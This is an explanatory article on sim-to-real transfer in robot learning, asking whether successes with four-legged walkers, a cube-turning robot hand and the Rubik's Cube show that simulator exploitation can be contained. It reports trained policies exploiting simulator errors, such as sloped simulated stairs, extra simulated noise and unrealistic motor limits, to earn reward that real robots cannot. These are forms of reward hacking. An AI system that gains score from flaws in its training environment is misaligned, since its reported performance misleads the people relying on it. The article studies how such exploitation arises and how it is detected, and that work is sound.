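# Successful sim-to-real transfer as evidence that simulator exploitation can be contained

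## What simulator exploitation is and what containing it would mean

Sim-to-real transfer is the practice of training a robot's controller in a computer simulation and then running it on the physical machine. Engineers have used it to make four-legged robots walk over rough ground, a robot hand turn a cube between its fingers, and a racing drone fly fast enough to beat human champions. But no simulator copies the world exactly. Simulator exploitation occurs when a training process that searches hard for high scores settles on behaviour that scores well only because the simulator is wrong. The same hazard arises wherever someone optimizes against an imperfect model, so the robots that did work in reality bear on the wider question of how far, and by what means, people can contain such exploitation.

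### Training in a simulator

A policy is the rule that maps what a robot observes to what it does next. It is usually a neural network. Reinforcement learning trains it by trial and error: at each step the policy receives a description of the situation and issues an action, and the designers' program returns a number, the reward, meant to reflect how well things are going. Training then adjusts the network so as to raise the expected total reward,

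J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where π is the policy and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The process that makes these adjustments is an optimizer. The word can also cover an agent that itself searches for high-scoring actions while it runs, but in the robot cases the optimizer is the training process.

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017), Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a robot arm in this way to push a puck to a target on a table. The policy received 52 numbers, including the joint angles and the puck's position, and returned a target angle for each of the seven joints. The reward was 0 when the puck was close enough to the target and −1 otherwise, so it did not specify how to push.

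Training took about 100 million steps, which a cluster of 100 processor cores simulated in roughly eight hours. One physical arm, acting 25 times a second, would have needed more than six weeks of uninterrupted motion, with someone there to put the puck back. Earlier researchers also found training on hardware slow. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, cites an experiment in which a small wheeled robot took 65 hours to evolve collision-free navigation on the hardware itself. Physical training also wears out machines and can endanger whatever is near them, because exploration means trying actions with unknown results. In a simulator, a fall damages nothing, and thousands of copies of the robot can practise at once.

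### The reality gap and the sim-to-real gap

A policy trained in simulation learns how the simulator behaves, including where it differs from the real system. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) write in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* that simulators commonly treat flexible parts as rigid, assume that motors respond instantly, and leave out the battery, whose voltage sags under load. The reality gap is the sum of such differences in dynamics, sensing and actuation. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey were already using the term in 1995, in *Noise and The Reality Gap*.

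The sim-to-real gap is something else. It belongs to a particular policy, and it is a difference between two scores. Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, define it as

G(π) = ψ_sim(π) − ψ_real(π),

where ψ is any measure of performance, applied identically in the simulator and in reality. Suppose that policy A brings the puck to its target in 90% of simulated trials and 86% of real ones. Its gap is 0.90 − 0.86 = 0.04. Policy B manages 97% in simulation and 40% in reality, a gap of 0.57. An optimizer that receives only simulated scores will prefer B.

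Definitions of the gap vary, which matters when comparing results. Aljalbout and colleagues take the absolute value of the difference, which hides its direction. The signed version shows whether the simulator overestimated or underestimated the policy's real performance, and both happen. *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022) uses the same name for the distance between the policy's real performance and the best that any policy could achieve in reality. This measure can reveal failures that G(π) misses, because a policy that fails 90% of the time in both simulation and reality has a G(π) of zero. A small G(π) is therefore worth reporting only alongside the real score. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the signed definition from robots to language-model agents that call software tools, and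 sorts the causes of the gap into mismatches of observation, action, transition and reward.

### Fragility, exploitation and the wrong reward

When a policy works in simulation and fails on the robot, at least three different things may have gone wrong.

The policy may simply be fragile. If the simulator sets the friction in a joint slightly too low, an arm trained there may stop short of its target on real hardware. Joint friction is real, so a policy should account for it, but the simulator's value was slightly wrong and the policy was not robust to the error.

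Exploitation is a different failure, in which the simulator's error contributes to the score. Jakobi drew this distinction in 1997 for evolutionary robotics, which breeds controllers by selection. A modeller chooses which interactions between the robot and its surroundings to simulate faithfully, and fills in the rest with arbitrary values. Jakobi argued that to transfer to reality, a controller must rely only on the faithfully modelled part ("base set exclusive") and tolerate the inaccuracies that remain there ("base set robust"). A fragile policy lacks that tolerance, whereas an exploiting policy relies on something with no counterpart in the real world, which can be surprisingly innocuous. In experiments that Jakobi and colleagues ran in 1995, the simulator had more noise than the real robot encountered. Because the extra noise was present in every trial, evolution produced controllers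 that used it. They scored reliably in simulation but failed badly on the real robot. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) reports a cruder exploit, in which simulated robots slid along walls.

In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) studied simulators that are neural networks, trained on recordings of a four-legged robot, the ANYmal D, to predict its next state. The recordings contained 200 seconds of steady trotting and no falls. Singh rebuilt the published simulator from this dataset, trained policies inside three rebuilt versions, and then ran the policies in a conventional physics model, where they fell in all 80 episodes. Inside the learned simulators, the same policies had earned returns of 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79. A policy trained in the originally released simulator earned only 2.07 but fell in just 10% of its test episodes. The rebuilt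 simulators had no examples of falls in their training data and ended at most 0.2% of their episodes in a fall, so a gait that would topple a robot was not penalized. The experiment is good evidence of how exploitation arises, but Singh tested the policies in a second simulator rather than on hardware, so it doesn't show how often exploitation makes a physical robot fail.

The remaining possibility is that the reward describes the wrong goal. Da and colleagues point out that researchers often design rewards around what is convenient in the simulator, and so overlook cases that occur in reality. In Singh's audit, the training reward included a penalty for uncertainty, meant to keep policies away from states that the simulator predicted poorly. In one simulator the penalty outweighed anything a policy could earn by walking, and training produced a policy that ended the episode after a single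 step. The main test score was also flawed, since policies that stood still and ignored every command scored 9.9 and 9.7, slightly above the 9.4 of some policies that walked but often fell. A better simulator would not have fixed this, because a robot that earns its reward by standing still will also stand still in reality, score the same there, and show a sim-to-real gap near zero. Wrong rewards are a serious but separate problem, since a policy exploits a simulator only when it gains score from an error in the simulator.

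A failed transfer alone is not enough to tell whether a policy exploited the simulator or just couldn't handle conditions it hadn't trained on. When Peng and colleagues repeated their puck experiment with the simulated delay between actions held fixed, success on the real arm dropped from 89% to 29%. The policy could have learned to exploit the simulator's perfectly regular timing, or it could simply have been unable to cope with irregular timing.

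A failure in simulation can be caused by the simulator rather than the policy. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an episode in which a policy set a can down in a basket and the can accelerated from 0.2 to 22 metres per second within one physics step, while no part of the robot was touching it. The benchmark recorded a failure. The physics engine had reported an overlap between the can and the basket's thin wall when they were not touching, and had immediately pushed them apart. The false overlap in such cases is typically about two centimetres. This kind of error lowers the simulated score and can make the gap between simulated and real scores negative. Zhou and colleagues identified the cause by replaying the recorded actions exactly with one simulator parameter changed, and the replay passed the benchmark's own check.

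One way to diagnose exploitation is to correct the suspected simulator error, run the policy again, and see whether its simulated score collapses. A collapse shows that the policy depended on the error. But a policy that is merely fragile may collapse too, so someone still has to examine the behaviour and work out what the policy gained from the error.

### Containment as a claim that can be tested

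Containment means keeping the sim-to-real gap small for the policy that the optimizer selects. To test this, an experimenter first fixes the task, the score, the conditions of the real trial and the largest gap that would still count as small, then runs the selected policy on the real system. The cleanest version is zero-shot transfer, in which the policy receives no further training on the real system. Trying twenty policies on the robot and reporting the best would spoil the test, because the reported policy would have been chosen partly for its real-world performance.

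Selection matters because a simulator can be accurate for ordinary behaviour and badly wrong for the behaviour that an optimizer seeks out. Separately, selecting by simulated score inflates that score. Aljalbout and colleagues formalize the dynamics part of the reality gap as an average error over the states and actions of the real system. A policy that strays from those states and actions can meet errors far larger than the average. The failed policies in Singh's experiments had strayed, with states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as those of a competent policy. Singh also adjusted the released simulator with data from the test physics. All 18 adjusted copies predicted that physics better than the original did over both one and eight steps, but 13 of them still produced failing policies.

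A policy can also perform about as well in reality as in simulation when the simulator models the robot's motion poorly. Peng and colleagues calibrated their simulator so little that the real and simulated arms moved quite differently when given identical commands, yet their best policy succeeded in 91% of simulated trials and 89% of real ones. Exploitation can therefore be contained without a perfect simulator, though making a simulator more accurate may not be enough to contain it.

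Engineers rely mainly on three techniques to get there:

- System identification means measuring the real system in order to set the simulator's parameters. Besides masses and friction, engineers measure things like the delay between a command and the motion that follows.
- Domain randomization means training across many simulators whose parameters are drawn at random, so that a trick which works in only one of them earns little. Peng and colleagues varied 95 parameters, letting each link of the arm weigh anything from a quarter to four times its nominal mass.
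- A residual model is a model, fitted to real data, of what the simulator gets wrong. Engineers add its corrections to the simulator's output when no choice of parameters would make the simulator match, as when a program built for rigid bodies has to represent a flexible one.

When a policy trained with one of these techniques transfers with a small gap, the technique may have blocked an exploit that training would otherwise have found. Or there may have been nothing to block, because the simulator was already good enough for the task or the optimizer was too weak to find its flaws. A video of a robot walking is compatible with both explanations. An ablation, which repeats the experiment without the technique, can distinguish them. If the same optimizer on the same task then produces a policy that fails in reality, the technique helped the original policy transfer.

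The puck experiment comes with such a comparison. Peng and colleagues trained networks with and without an internal memory, and ran one version without randomization:

| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| With memory, randomized training | 0.91 | 0.89 | 28 |
| Without memory, randomized training | 0.83 | 0.67 | 12 |
| Without memory, no randomization | 0.51 | 0.00 | 10 |

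The contrast between the top and bottom rows is striking, but two things change between them. The lower two rows are a fair comparison because only randomization changes, and it raised a memoryless policy's success from zero in ten real trials to about two thirds. The numbers of trials are small, but the difference is large enough to be meaningful anyway. The best policy also did worse on the real robot when parts of its training were removed separately. Its success rate fell to 25% without simulated sensor noise and to 48% with the puck's friction held constant.

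This is solid evidence that randomization made the transfer work, but weaker evidence that it contained exploitation. The unrandomized policy scored 0.51 in simulators with randomized physics, which it had never encountered in training. The comparison omits its score in its own training simulator, the one it could have exploited. A policy that was fragile but exploited nothing would produce the same row of results. A more informative ablation would show the unrandomized policy scoring high in its training simulator and low in reality, with its advantage in simulation traced to an identifiable error, and the randomized policy scoring well in both.

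People who accept that the walking robots, the cube-turning hand and the racing drone worked still disagree about what those successes show. Some think that measuring where a simulator is wrong, correcting what can be corrected and training for the remaining errors is a general engineering method for containment that should carry over to new systems. Others think the successes apply only to narrow physical tasks that engineers already know how to model well. A third group thinks the successes relied on conditions that don't hold for agents in open-ended environments, where designers cannot list or model the possible states, actions and goals in advance.

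## Four-legged walking: a simulator corrected with measured motor behaviour

ANYmal is a four-legged robot about the size of a medium dog, weighing roughly 32 kg, with three motorized joints in each leg. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (2019), Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues trained policies in simulation that made it walk, run and get up after a fall, then ran them on the physical robot. They also trained policies with cruder models of the motors and tested those on the robot, which shows how much the motor model contributed.

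### Learning how the joints respond

Most of ANYmal is easy to simulate. Its links are stiff and turn on good bearings, so the standard equations for rigid bodies describe them well. The team already had a fast program for computing contact between the feet and the ground.

The joints are much harder to simulate. Each contains an electric motor, a gearbox and a spring. The policy sends each joint a target angle instead of setting its torque (turning force) directly. Software in the joint converts the target into a desired torque, then a current, then a voltage. The motor winds up the spring through the gearbox, and the spring moves the leg. These stages add delays, and the robot has no direct access to many of the quantities in between. An earlier hand-built model of such a joint needed nearly a hundred parameters.

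Hwangbo and colleagues kept the textbook physics for the body and learned the joints from data. They made the robot's feet trace waves of 5 to 10 cm at 1 to 25 cycles per second, touching the ground and lifting off again, and disturbed the robot by hand as it moved. Less than four minutes of this produced over a million samples, because all 12 joints are identical and the team recorded each one 400 times a second. They then fitted a small neural network, the "actuator net", which computes

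τ(t) = f(e(t), e(t − 0.01), e(t − 0.02), v(t), v(t − 0.01), v(t − 0.02)),

where τ is the joint's torque, e is the difference between its actual and target angles, v is its velocity, and times are in seconds. The short history makes up for the quantities that nobody can measure. The recordings had to cover a wide range of frequencies, since otherwise the simulated robot oscillated unnaturally even during training.

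### Training against an imperfect simulator

In training, the policy received the robot's estimated motion, its joint angles and a commanded velocity, and returned 12 target angles. The actuator net converted these into torques, which the rigid-body program used to move the robot. Target angles are more practical than torques because an untrained policy that outputs them roughly stands still, while one that outputs torques mostly falls over. On a desktop computer, the simulator alone ran about a thousand times faster than real time. A full training session, which included updating the policy, covered nine days of simulated walking in about four hours.

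The masses in the design files could be wrong by as much as 20%, because the files left out cables and electronics. The team therefore trained across 30 versions of the robot, varying link masses by up to 15% and shifting joints and centres of mass by up to 2 cm. They also added noise to the simulated velocity readings. The mass range was narrow compared with the puck experiment, where a link could weigh four times its nominal mass, and the cube-turning hand also relied on randomization far more heavily than this robot did.

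The reward included a smoothness penalty proportional to ‖τ(t) − τ(t − 1)‖², the squared change in joint torques from one step to the next. Part of its purpose was to compensate for a weakness in the actuator net, whose inputs are 0.01 seconds apart and can miss behaviour above about 100 Hz. The penalty doesn't correct the simulator's errors at high frequencies, but it makes training less likely to produce a policy that exploits them, because abrupt torque changes lower the reward.

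### What happened with worse motor models

For the ablation, Hwangbo and colleagues replaced the actuator net with two other motor models in turn and changed nothing else in the training procedure. The first was an ideal motor that delivers any requested torque instantly. The second was a hand-built model that combined the joint's actual control software with measured parameters, and they spent more than a week tuning it. On the real robot, the legs shook violently and neither policy could take a single step without falling.

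On recordings held back from fitting, the actuator net's average torque error was 0.740 newton-metres (Nm), against 3.55 Nm for the ideal motor model. On motions produced by the trained walking policies, the errors were 0.966 Nm and 5.74 Nm. The second pair matters more because it covers the motions that training selected. The actuator net's error probably rose partly because the policies, like those in Singh's audit, strayed from the recorded data. But the ideal model was never fitted to any data, and its error rose by an even larger proportion, so that can't be the whole explanation. The policies' motions were probably also harder to predict, with sharper changes of torque. Testing on the held-back recordings somewhat understated the actuator net's error in use.

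Hwangbo and colleagues wrote that the shaking was "probably" due to delays that the models did not represent properly, and feedback theory makes that plausible. If motors respond instantly, a policy can correct a wobble with a strong, immediate movement. With a delay, each correction arrives late and pushes the leg too far, and the next one overshoots in the other direction. This explanation leaves open whether the shaking was a sign of exploitation. It would be fragility if the policy had simply never trained with realistic delays, and exploitation if the policy had earned extra simulated reward through rapid corrections that no real motor could make.

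The robot still shook with the hand-built model, even though that model included delays and so gave the policy no instant motor to exploit. This is some evidence of fragility rather than exploitation, but a policy can exploit small timing errors as well as large ones. Hwangbo and colleagues did not report running the failed policies in the simulator with the actuator net to see what reward they lost and why, which would have helped to settle the question. Their ablation is strong evidence that the actuator net made transfer possible, but only suggestive evidence that it prevented exploitation.

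It also shows that the other precautions alone were not enough, since the failed policies had trained with the same 30 robot versions, sensor noise and smoothness penalty. A later experiment from the same laboratory suggests that the varied masses weren't necessary. Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, trained three policies for a newer ANYmal without randomizing its dynamics. The policy trained without a motor model could turn on the spot, but it lost control within about three seconds of walking forward, and a safety crane caught the robot. The other two policies, one trained with the manufacturer's newer actuator network and one with a simpler fitted model, both walked.

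### Results on the robot

With the original actuator net, the fastest policy reached 1.58 m/s in simulation and 1.5 m/s on the robot, a gap of about 5%. The previous record for ANYmal was 1.2 m/s. The policy used the joints' maximum torque and speed, so staying well within the robot's limits doesn't explain the small gap. A separate policy for following commands walked for five minutes without a failure.

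Getting up after a fall was a tougher test of the simulator, because the robot may be lying on its own legs and touching the ground in many places. The policy worked on its first attempt on hardware. Hwangbo and colleagues then relaxed the constraints on joint velocity, and the robot righted itself from all nine poses they tried, including one that was almost upside down. Those nine successes therefore came from a policy they had adjusted after seeing it on the real robot.

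The team kept using the policies for more than three months without retraining them. During that time they changed the robot's configuration, adding roughly 2 kg, and fitted a new drive with a spring three times as stiff. The policies could evidently tolerate some error in the motor model, but not the errors in the two ablated versions.

### From the laboratory floor to mud and stairs

All of this took place on flat ground. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020), Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues kept the actuator nets and took ANYmal into forests, streams and snow. The policy used no cameras, only joint sensors and an inertial sensor in the body. It had trained only on rigid slopes, steps and stairs, yet it crossed mud, loose rubble and thick vegetation without falling. It also climbed steps of up to 13.4 cm while carrying a 10 kg load that the simulator had never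 included. In an underground robotics competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, the policy controlled two robots for four one-hour missions without a failure.

Three changes to the training helped. First, the policy received a two-second history of its sensor readings, so it could infer that a foot had caught on something. Second, a "teacher" policy learned with full knowledge of the terrain, and a "student" policy then learned to imitate it using only the sensors on the real robot. Without the teacher, the student never learned to walk. Third, an automatic curriculum kept choosing terrain that the current policy could cross between 50% and 90% of the time. Lee and colleagues ran these ablations in simulation, so the results show which changes helped the policy learn but don't show whether they helped it transfer to the real robot.

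The robot's success in mud is encouraging for containment because the simulator didn't model mud. An omission like this gives an optimizer little to exploit, since a policy can't earn reward from false mud physics if the simulator has no mud. The policy had to be robust enough in general to cope with something new. However, the robot could only trot, and it would walk off a cliff if someone commanded it to.

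Giving the robot a view of the terrain made it faster, but also introduced a new source of simulator error. In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) supplied the policy with terrain heights from cameras or laser scanners. The simulator stored terrain as a grid of heights, which cannot represent a vertical surface, so the face of each simulated stair sloped slightly. The team found that policies exploited this slope and transferred poorly, so they rebuilt the stairs from boxes, which have vertical sides.

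This is a clearer case of exploitation than the shaking legs, since the researchers identified both the error and the behaviour that depended on it. An accurate motor model and randomized masses could not have prevented it, because neither changes the shape of a stair. Someone had to notice the problem and fix that part of the simulator.

Miki and colleagues also trained the policy on terrain maps whose heights they had deliberately shifted or replaced with noise, so that it learned to rely on touch when vision failed. The resulting controller walked at 1.2 m/s, twice the speed of the blind one, and reliably climbed steps of up to 30.5 cm. It completed a 2.2 km mountain hike in 78 minutes, close to the 76 minutes that a hiking planner suggests for people, and never fell in any field deployment. However, the policy treats ground hidden from its sensors as if it continued smoothly, so it might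 step off a narrow ledge. It also cannot free a leg stuck in a hole or climb onto a high platform.

### Newer robots and the limits of their motors

More recent work has largely returned to modelling the motors. Bjelonic and colleagues developed a method that needs neither torque sensors nor a neural network. They hang the robot in the air, move its joints through a wave of rising frequency for about 20 seconds, and record the angles. A search across 4,096 simulated copies then adjusts each joint's inertia, damping, friction and angle offset, plus one delay for the whole robot, until the simulated angles match the recorded ones. For 12 joints, that makes 4 × 12 + 1 = 49 parameters. The fitted delay for ANYmal was 7.5 milliseconds.

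The method worked on the three main robots, all four-legged, and the team has also used it on ten other machines, including humanoids. The fitted values are not always physically correct. The fitted inertia of one hip joint was about four times what its motor would suggest, apparently because it compensated for errors in the modelled leg. This is harmless while conditions stay similar, but Bjelonic and colleagues say that the method fails when its assumptions don't hold, for example if the robot's structure flexes too much or its joints behave differently as they warm up.

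It also misses anything that does not show up when the legs swing freely. In running tests, ANYmal reached about 4 m/s in simulation but only about 3 m/s in reality, because its battery could not supply more than 32 amps. The policy's extra speed in simulation depended on electrical power that the real robot didn't have. This fits the definition of exploitation, but it is a mild case because the robot still ran faster than any ANYmal before it.

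*Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related electrical limit. The faster a motor spins, the less of its supply voltage is left to produce torque. Common models underestimate this loss, so they allow too much torque at high speed. Tao and colleagues calculated the limit more accurately, enforced it in the simulator, and trained the 36.5 kg robot BlackPanther2 to run at 11.65 m/s outdoors.

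| Robot and study | Top speed in simulation | Top speed on the ground | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANYmal, Hwangbo and colleagues | 1.58 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 5% |
| ANYmal, Bjelonic and colleagues | about 4 m/s | about 3 m/s | 25% |
| BlackPanther2, Tao and colleagues | 12.4 m/s | 11.65 m/s | 6% |

Tao and colleagues list gaps of 9% to 39% for three earlier running robots. The fastest robot here has one of the smallest gaps, so speed alone does not determine its size. These comparisons are rough because the robots and test conditions differ. BlackPanther2 reached 13.2 m/s on a treadmill, faster than its simulated maximum.

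Tao and colleagues say that policies exploit unrealistic motor limits. When they removed the link between torque and speed during training, the policy reached only 11.0 m/s in a second simulator with realistic constraints, compared with 12.4 m/s for the full method. Their explanation is convincing: the policy learns to demand torque that the motor cannot produce, then loses power and pitches back and forth when the limit takes effect. But they ran this ablation in simulation, so it does not show how much the better motor model narrowed the gap on the real robot.

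### Harder tasks and different machines

Actuator networks became popular for four-legged walking, but *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks* (2026) describes their use elsewhere as spreading only slowly. One obstacle is that many robots have no torque sensors. Fey, Margolis and colleagues (2025) faced this problem with an arm mounted on a four-legged robot in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Athletic Loco-Manipulation*. They used reinforcement learning to train a residual model, rewarding it for adding torques that made the simulated joints move like the real ones.

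Fey and colleagues' tasks also gave the optimizer more freedom. A walking policy is rewarded for matching a commanded speed, but theirs was rewarded for throwing a ball as far as possible, and they warn that such open-ended rewards encourage policies to exploit simulator errors. They compared six versions of the simulator using the arm alone. Policies trained with a conventional actuator network or with fitted friction values threw well in simulation but lost much of that advantage on hardware. The residual model gave the longest real throws and the smallest gap between simulation and hardware. However, the conventional network was at a disadvantage because the team had to estimate its torque data from motor current.

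During development, the athletic motions also broke parts of the arm. The team reinforced the arm with extra supports and updated the simulated masses to match. This partly closed the reality gap by changing the robot, an option that is easy to overlook when discussion focuses on better simulators.

Hydraulic robots pose a different difficulty, because their joints share a fluid supply and affect one another. Hwangbo and colleagues had warned in 2019 that modelling each joint separately might not work for such robots. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion for a Heavy Hydraulic Robot Using an Actuator Model*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that, for a robot weighing more than 300 kg, a short formula with four fitted coefficients predicted torque more accurately than neural networks using the same 20 seconds of walking data. At 0.4 m/s the formula's typical torque error was 7.45 Nm, against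 27.4 Nm for the best network. The networks also failed during policy training, when simulated robots fell and hit the ground in ways the walking data had not covered. The formula included a term for such impacts.

In both this experiment and the ANYmal one, the better model was the one that remained usable in the situations that training produced. The learned model beat the hand-built one only on ANYmal, where the recordings were longer and deliberately varied, with people disturbing the robot. The hydraulic robot's success is also narrower, since it walked indoors on a flat floor at up to 1 m/s.

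Even familiar robots on flat ground behave differently in simulation and in reality. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) reports that an unmodified Unitree Go2, a widely sold four-legged robot, drifted forward when commanded to walk sideways. A residual model of its motors improved its performance. *QuadVerse* (2026) attributes the main remaining errors for such robots to vision and ground contact as well as motor response, so a better motor model can remove only part of the gap.

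## Turning a cube in a robot hand: training across many randomized simulators

Turning a cube between the fingers of a robot hand is harder to simulate than walking. The fingers constantly touch and release the cube, and a small error in the simulated friction can decide whether it turns or falls. Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI did not have a simulator as accurate as ANYmal's. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), they trained a policy across a wide range of simulators, then ran it on a physical hand.

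The Shadow Dexterous Hand has five fingers, and 20 motors in its base move its 24 joints by pulling on tendons. Each trial starts with a block on the palm and a target orientation. Once the block comes within 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) of the target, a new target appears. The score is the number of targets the hand reaches in a row before it drops the block, spends 80 seconds on one target, or gets to 50. In training, the reward at each step was

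r(t) = d(t) − d(t + 1),

where d is the angle left to turn. The policy gained an extra 5 for reaching a target and lost 20 for dropping the block.

### The simulator and its known errors

Andrychowicz and colleagues call their simulator "a rough approximation of the physical setup". It treated every surface as rigid and turned the joints directly, whereas the real hand moves them with tendons that have some slack.

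They began with system identification. They moved the real fingers through a fixed routine for a few minutes, then adjusted 264 parameter values until the simulated joints followed the recorded ones. Many of these values became the centres of the ranges for domain randomization. The team found that the centres had to be physically reasonable, so randomization didn't replace measurement. At the start of each episode, the program drew a new set of physical properties:

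| Property | Range, relative to its standard value |
|---|---|
| Size of the block | 95% to 105% |
| Masses of the block and the hand's parts | 50% to 150% |
| Surface friction | 70% to 130% |
| Damping in the joints | 30% to 300% |
| Strength of the motors' response | 75% to 150% |

The team also added effects that the physics program lacked. Each motor had a 50% chance of running one step late, or about 80 milliseconds, for the whole episode. A simple formula imitated the slack in the tendons. Simulated position markers sometimes froze for a second, as the real tracking system's markers did. Small random forces on the block stood in for other missing effects.

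The real hand has touch sensors in its fingertips, but the policy never received their readings. The sensors measure fluid pressure, which depends on the weather and the shape of the contact as well as on force, and the team saw no good way to simulate that. The team also withheld the joint-angle readings, which were noisy and hard to calibrate. The policy used the positions of the fingertips and the block, which a motion-capture system measured. In some versions, three ordinary cameras tracked the block instead. Leaving out a sensor is an easy way to contain exploitation, because a policy can't exploit errors in a simulated signal that it never receives.

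The policy was a neural network with memory, an internal state that it carried from one step to the next. The physical properties stayed fixed within an episode, so the first few movements could reveal, for example, how heavy the block was.

### What happened without each ingredient

For the ablation, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained additional policies, each with one component removed, and ran them on the real hand. Each row below is based on ten trials.

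| Training | Median consecutive rotations on the real hand |
|---|---|
| All randomizations, policy with memory | 13 |
| No noise in the observations | 8.5 |
| No physics randomization | 2 |
| No added unmodelled effects | 2 |
| No randomization at all | 0 |
| All randomizations, policy without memory | 3.5 |

The full policy's scores ranged from 1 to 50, so ten trials is a small sample, but the largest differences are hard to attribute to chance. Without randomization, six of the ten trials ended before the hand reached a single target, and the best trial reached six. The team alternated trials of the first five policies, so wear on the hand would have affected them all. The comparison with the memoryless policy is less reliable because the team tested it at a different time, and repairs in between may have changed the hand.

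Randomization made training take much longer. Without it, the policy needed about 3 years of simulated practice, which took 1.5 hours on OpenAI's computers. With full randomization, it needed about 100 years of practice, or 50 hours, to reach the same performance.

These figures show how well an unrandomized policy does in its own simulator, which Peng and colleagues left out of their puck experiment. The unrandomized policy did as well there as the randomized policy did in its simulators, but it had almost no success on the real hand. Either exploitation or fragility could explain this, and the team did not trace the simulated success to any particular simulator error.

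Removing the delays, slack and random forces hurt performance as much as removing the physics randomization. Varying the masses and friction evidently didn't make up for a missing delay, just as varying the masses hadn't made up for a poor motor model in training ANYmal's policies. Observation noise mattered more when cameras tracked the block. Leaving it out lowered the median from 11.5 to 3.5 with cameras, and from 13 to 8.5 with motion capture, which is very precise.

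### What randomization did not contain

The full policy had a median of 50 rotations in simulation and 13 on the real hand. Trials stopped at 50, so the true gap may have been larger. A version with the wrist locked had a median of 28.5 on the real hand. The hand had most often dropped the block while tilting its wrist downward, which locking the wrist prevented.

Other objects were harder. With an eight-sided prism, the median was 30 in simulation and 5 in reality, even after further training on the prism. With a sphere, the hand never managed more than a few rotations in a row. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest this was because they had not randomized the parameters that govern rolling, or because a rolling object is more sensitive to small flaws in the hand's surface.

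The simulator also left out the screw holes in the real hand, and the block's edges sometimes caught in them. This omission caused failures, whereas ANYmal could cross mud even though its simulator had none. The omission may also have led to exploitation, if training favoured sliding the block across places that are smooth only in the simulator. Or the policy may simply have had no experience of getting an edge unstuck.

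### The Rubik's Cube and automatic randomization

A year later, OpenAI reran the 2018 policy on its updated hand, and the median fell from 13 to 2, though it was still 50 in the updated simulator. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, attribute the drop to changes in the hardware and the simulator. They also say that the original ranges had taken months of manual tuning, with repeated checks on the robot. So although the 2018 policy had never trained on the real hand, the people who chose its training conditions had learned a good deal from it.

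Their replacement was automatic domain randomization. Training starts in a single simulator that uses the calibrated values. Each randomized parameter has a lower and an upper limit, which at first are equal. The program repeatedly sets one parameter to one of its limits, draws the others from their current ranges, and records how the policy does. After 240 such results it takes the average. If the policy reached at least 20 targets on average, the program moves that limit outward a little, and if it reached 10 or fewer, the program moves the limit back. The simulators therefore become more varied only as fast as the policy learns to cope. Akkaya and colleagues measure the overall spread as

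H = (1/d) Σ log(φᵢᴴ − φᵢᴸ),

where d is the number of parameters and φᵢᴸ and φᵢᴴ are the limits of parameter i. Wider ranges give a higher H.

They first tested the method on the block, with ten real trials for each policy:

| Policy | Spread H | Median in simulation | Median on the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy, run again | not given | 50 | 2 |
| New policy, ranges set by hand | −0.348 | 50 | 1 |
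| Automatic ranges, small | −0.881 | 15 | 0.5 |
| Automatic ranges, medium | −0.135 | 50 | 2 |
| Automatic ranges, large | 0.126 | 50 | 11.5 |
| Automatic ranges, extra large | 0.305 | 50 | 12.5 |
| Automatic ranges, largest | 0.393 | 50 | 42 |

Six of the seven policies have the same median in simulation, but their medians on the real hand range from 1 to 42. The averages are more troubling, because anyone choosing between two of the policies by simulated score would have picked the one that did worse on the real hand. The new policy with hand-set ranges averaged 42.5 rotations in simulation and 2.7 on the real hand, while the "large" automatic policy averaged 40.5 and 13.3. The simulated test favoured the first policy because it used much the same hand-set ranges that policy had trained on.

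Those two policies both trained for nearly 14 days with the same settings apart from the randomization, so comparing them gives good evidence that the automatic ranges improved transfer. The last two rows are weaker evidence that wider randomization itself helped, since those policies also trained for longer and with more computing power.

The Rubik's Cube was much harder to manipulate. An ordinary solving program worked out the moves, and the policy only had to carry them out by turning the top face or flipping the whole cube. To save labour, the team started with a solved cube and had the hand scramble it, which is about as difficult as solving it. The full sequence took 43 steps. In ten trials with a cube whose sensors reported the angle of each face, the best policy completed at least half the sequence 60% of the time and all of it 20% of the time. When cameras also had to supply the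 face angles, those rates fell to 20% and 0%, and the longest run ended after 31 steps. A policy trained with manually set randomization ranges never got halfway.

The Rubik's Cube policies trained for several months and accumulated roughly 13,000 years of simulated practice. The best one still worked to some extent with a rubber glove on the hand or with some fingers strapped together, although it had trained with neither. The team didn't count successes in those trials.

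### Better modelling still helped

Akkaya and colleagues also corrected the simulator in 2019. In each finger of the real hand except the thumb, one tendon links the last two joints, and the joint nearer the palm bends first. The 2018 simulator had moved both joints by about the same amount. The team added a simulated tendon and pulleys to reproduce the real motion, then recalibrated the hand. On a simplified Rubik's Cube with only two ways to move, the median number of face turns on the real hand rose from 5 to 15.5. Because the team made both changes together, the gain can't be attributed to the tendon model alone.

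A more accurate simulator wasn't enough, though. The policy with hand-set ranges in the table above trained in it and still had a median of 1 on the real robot.

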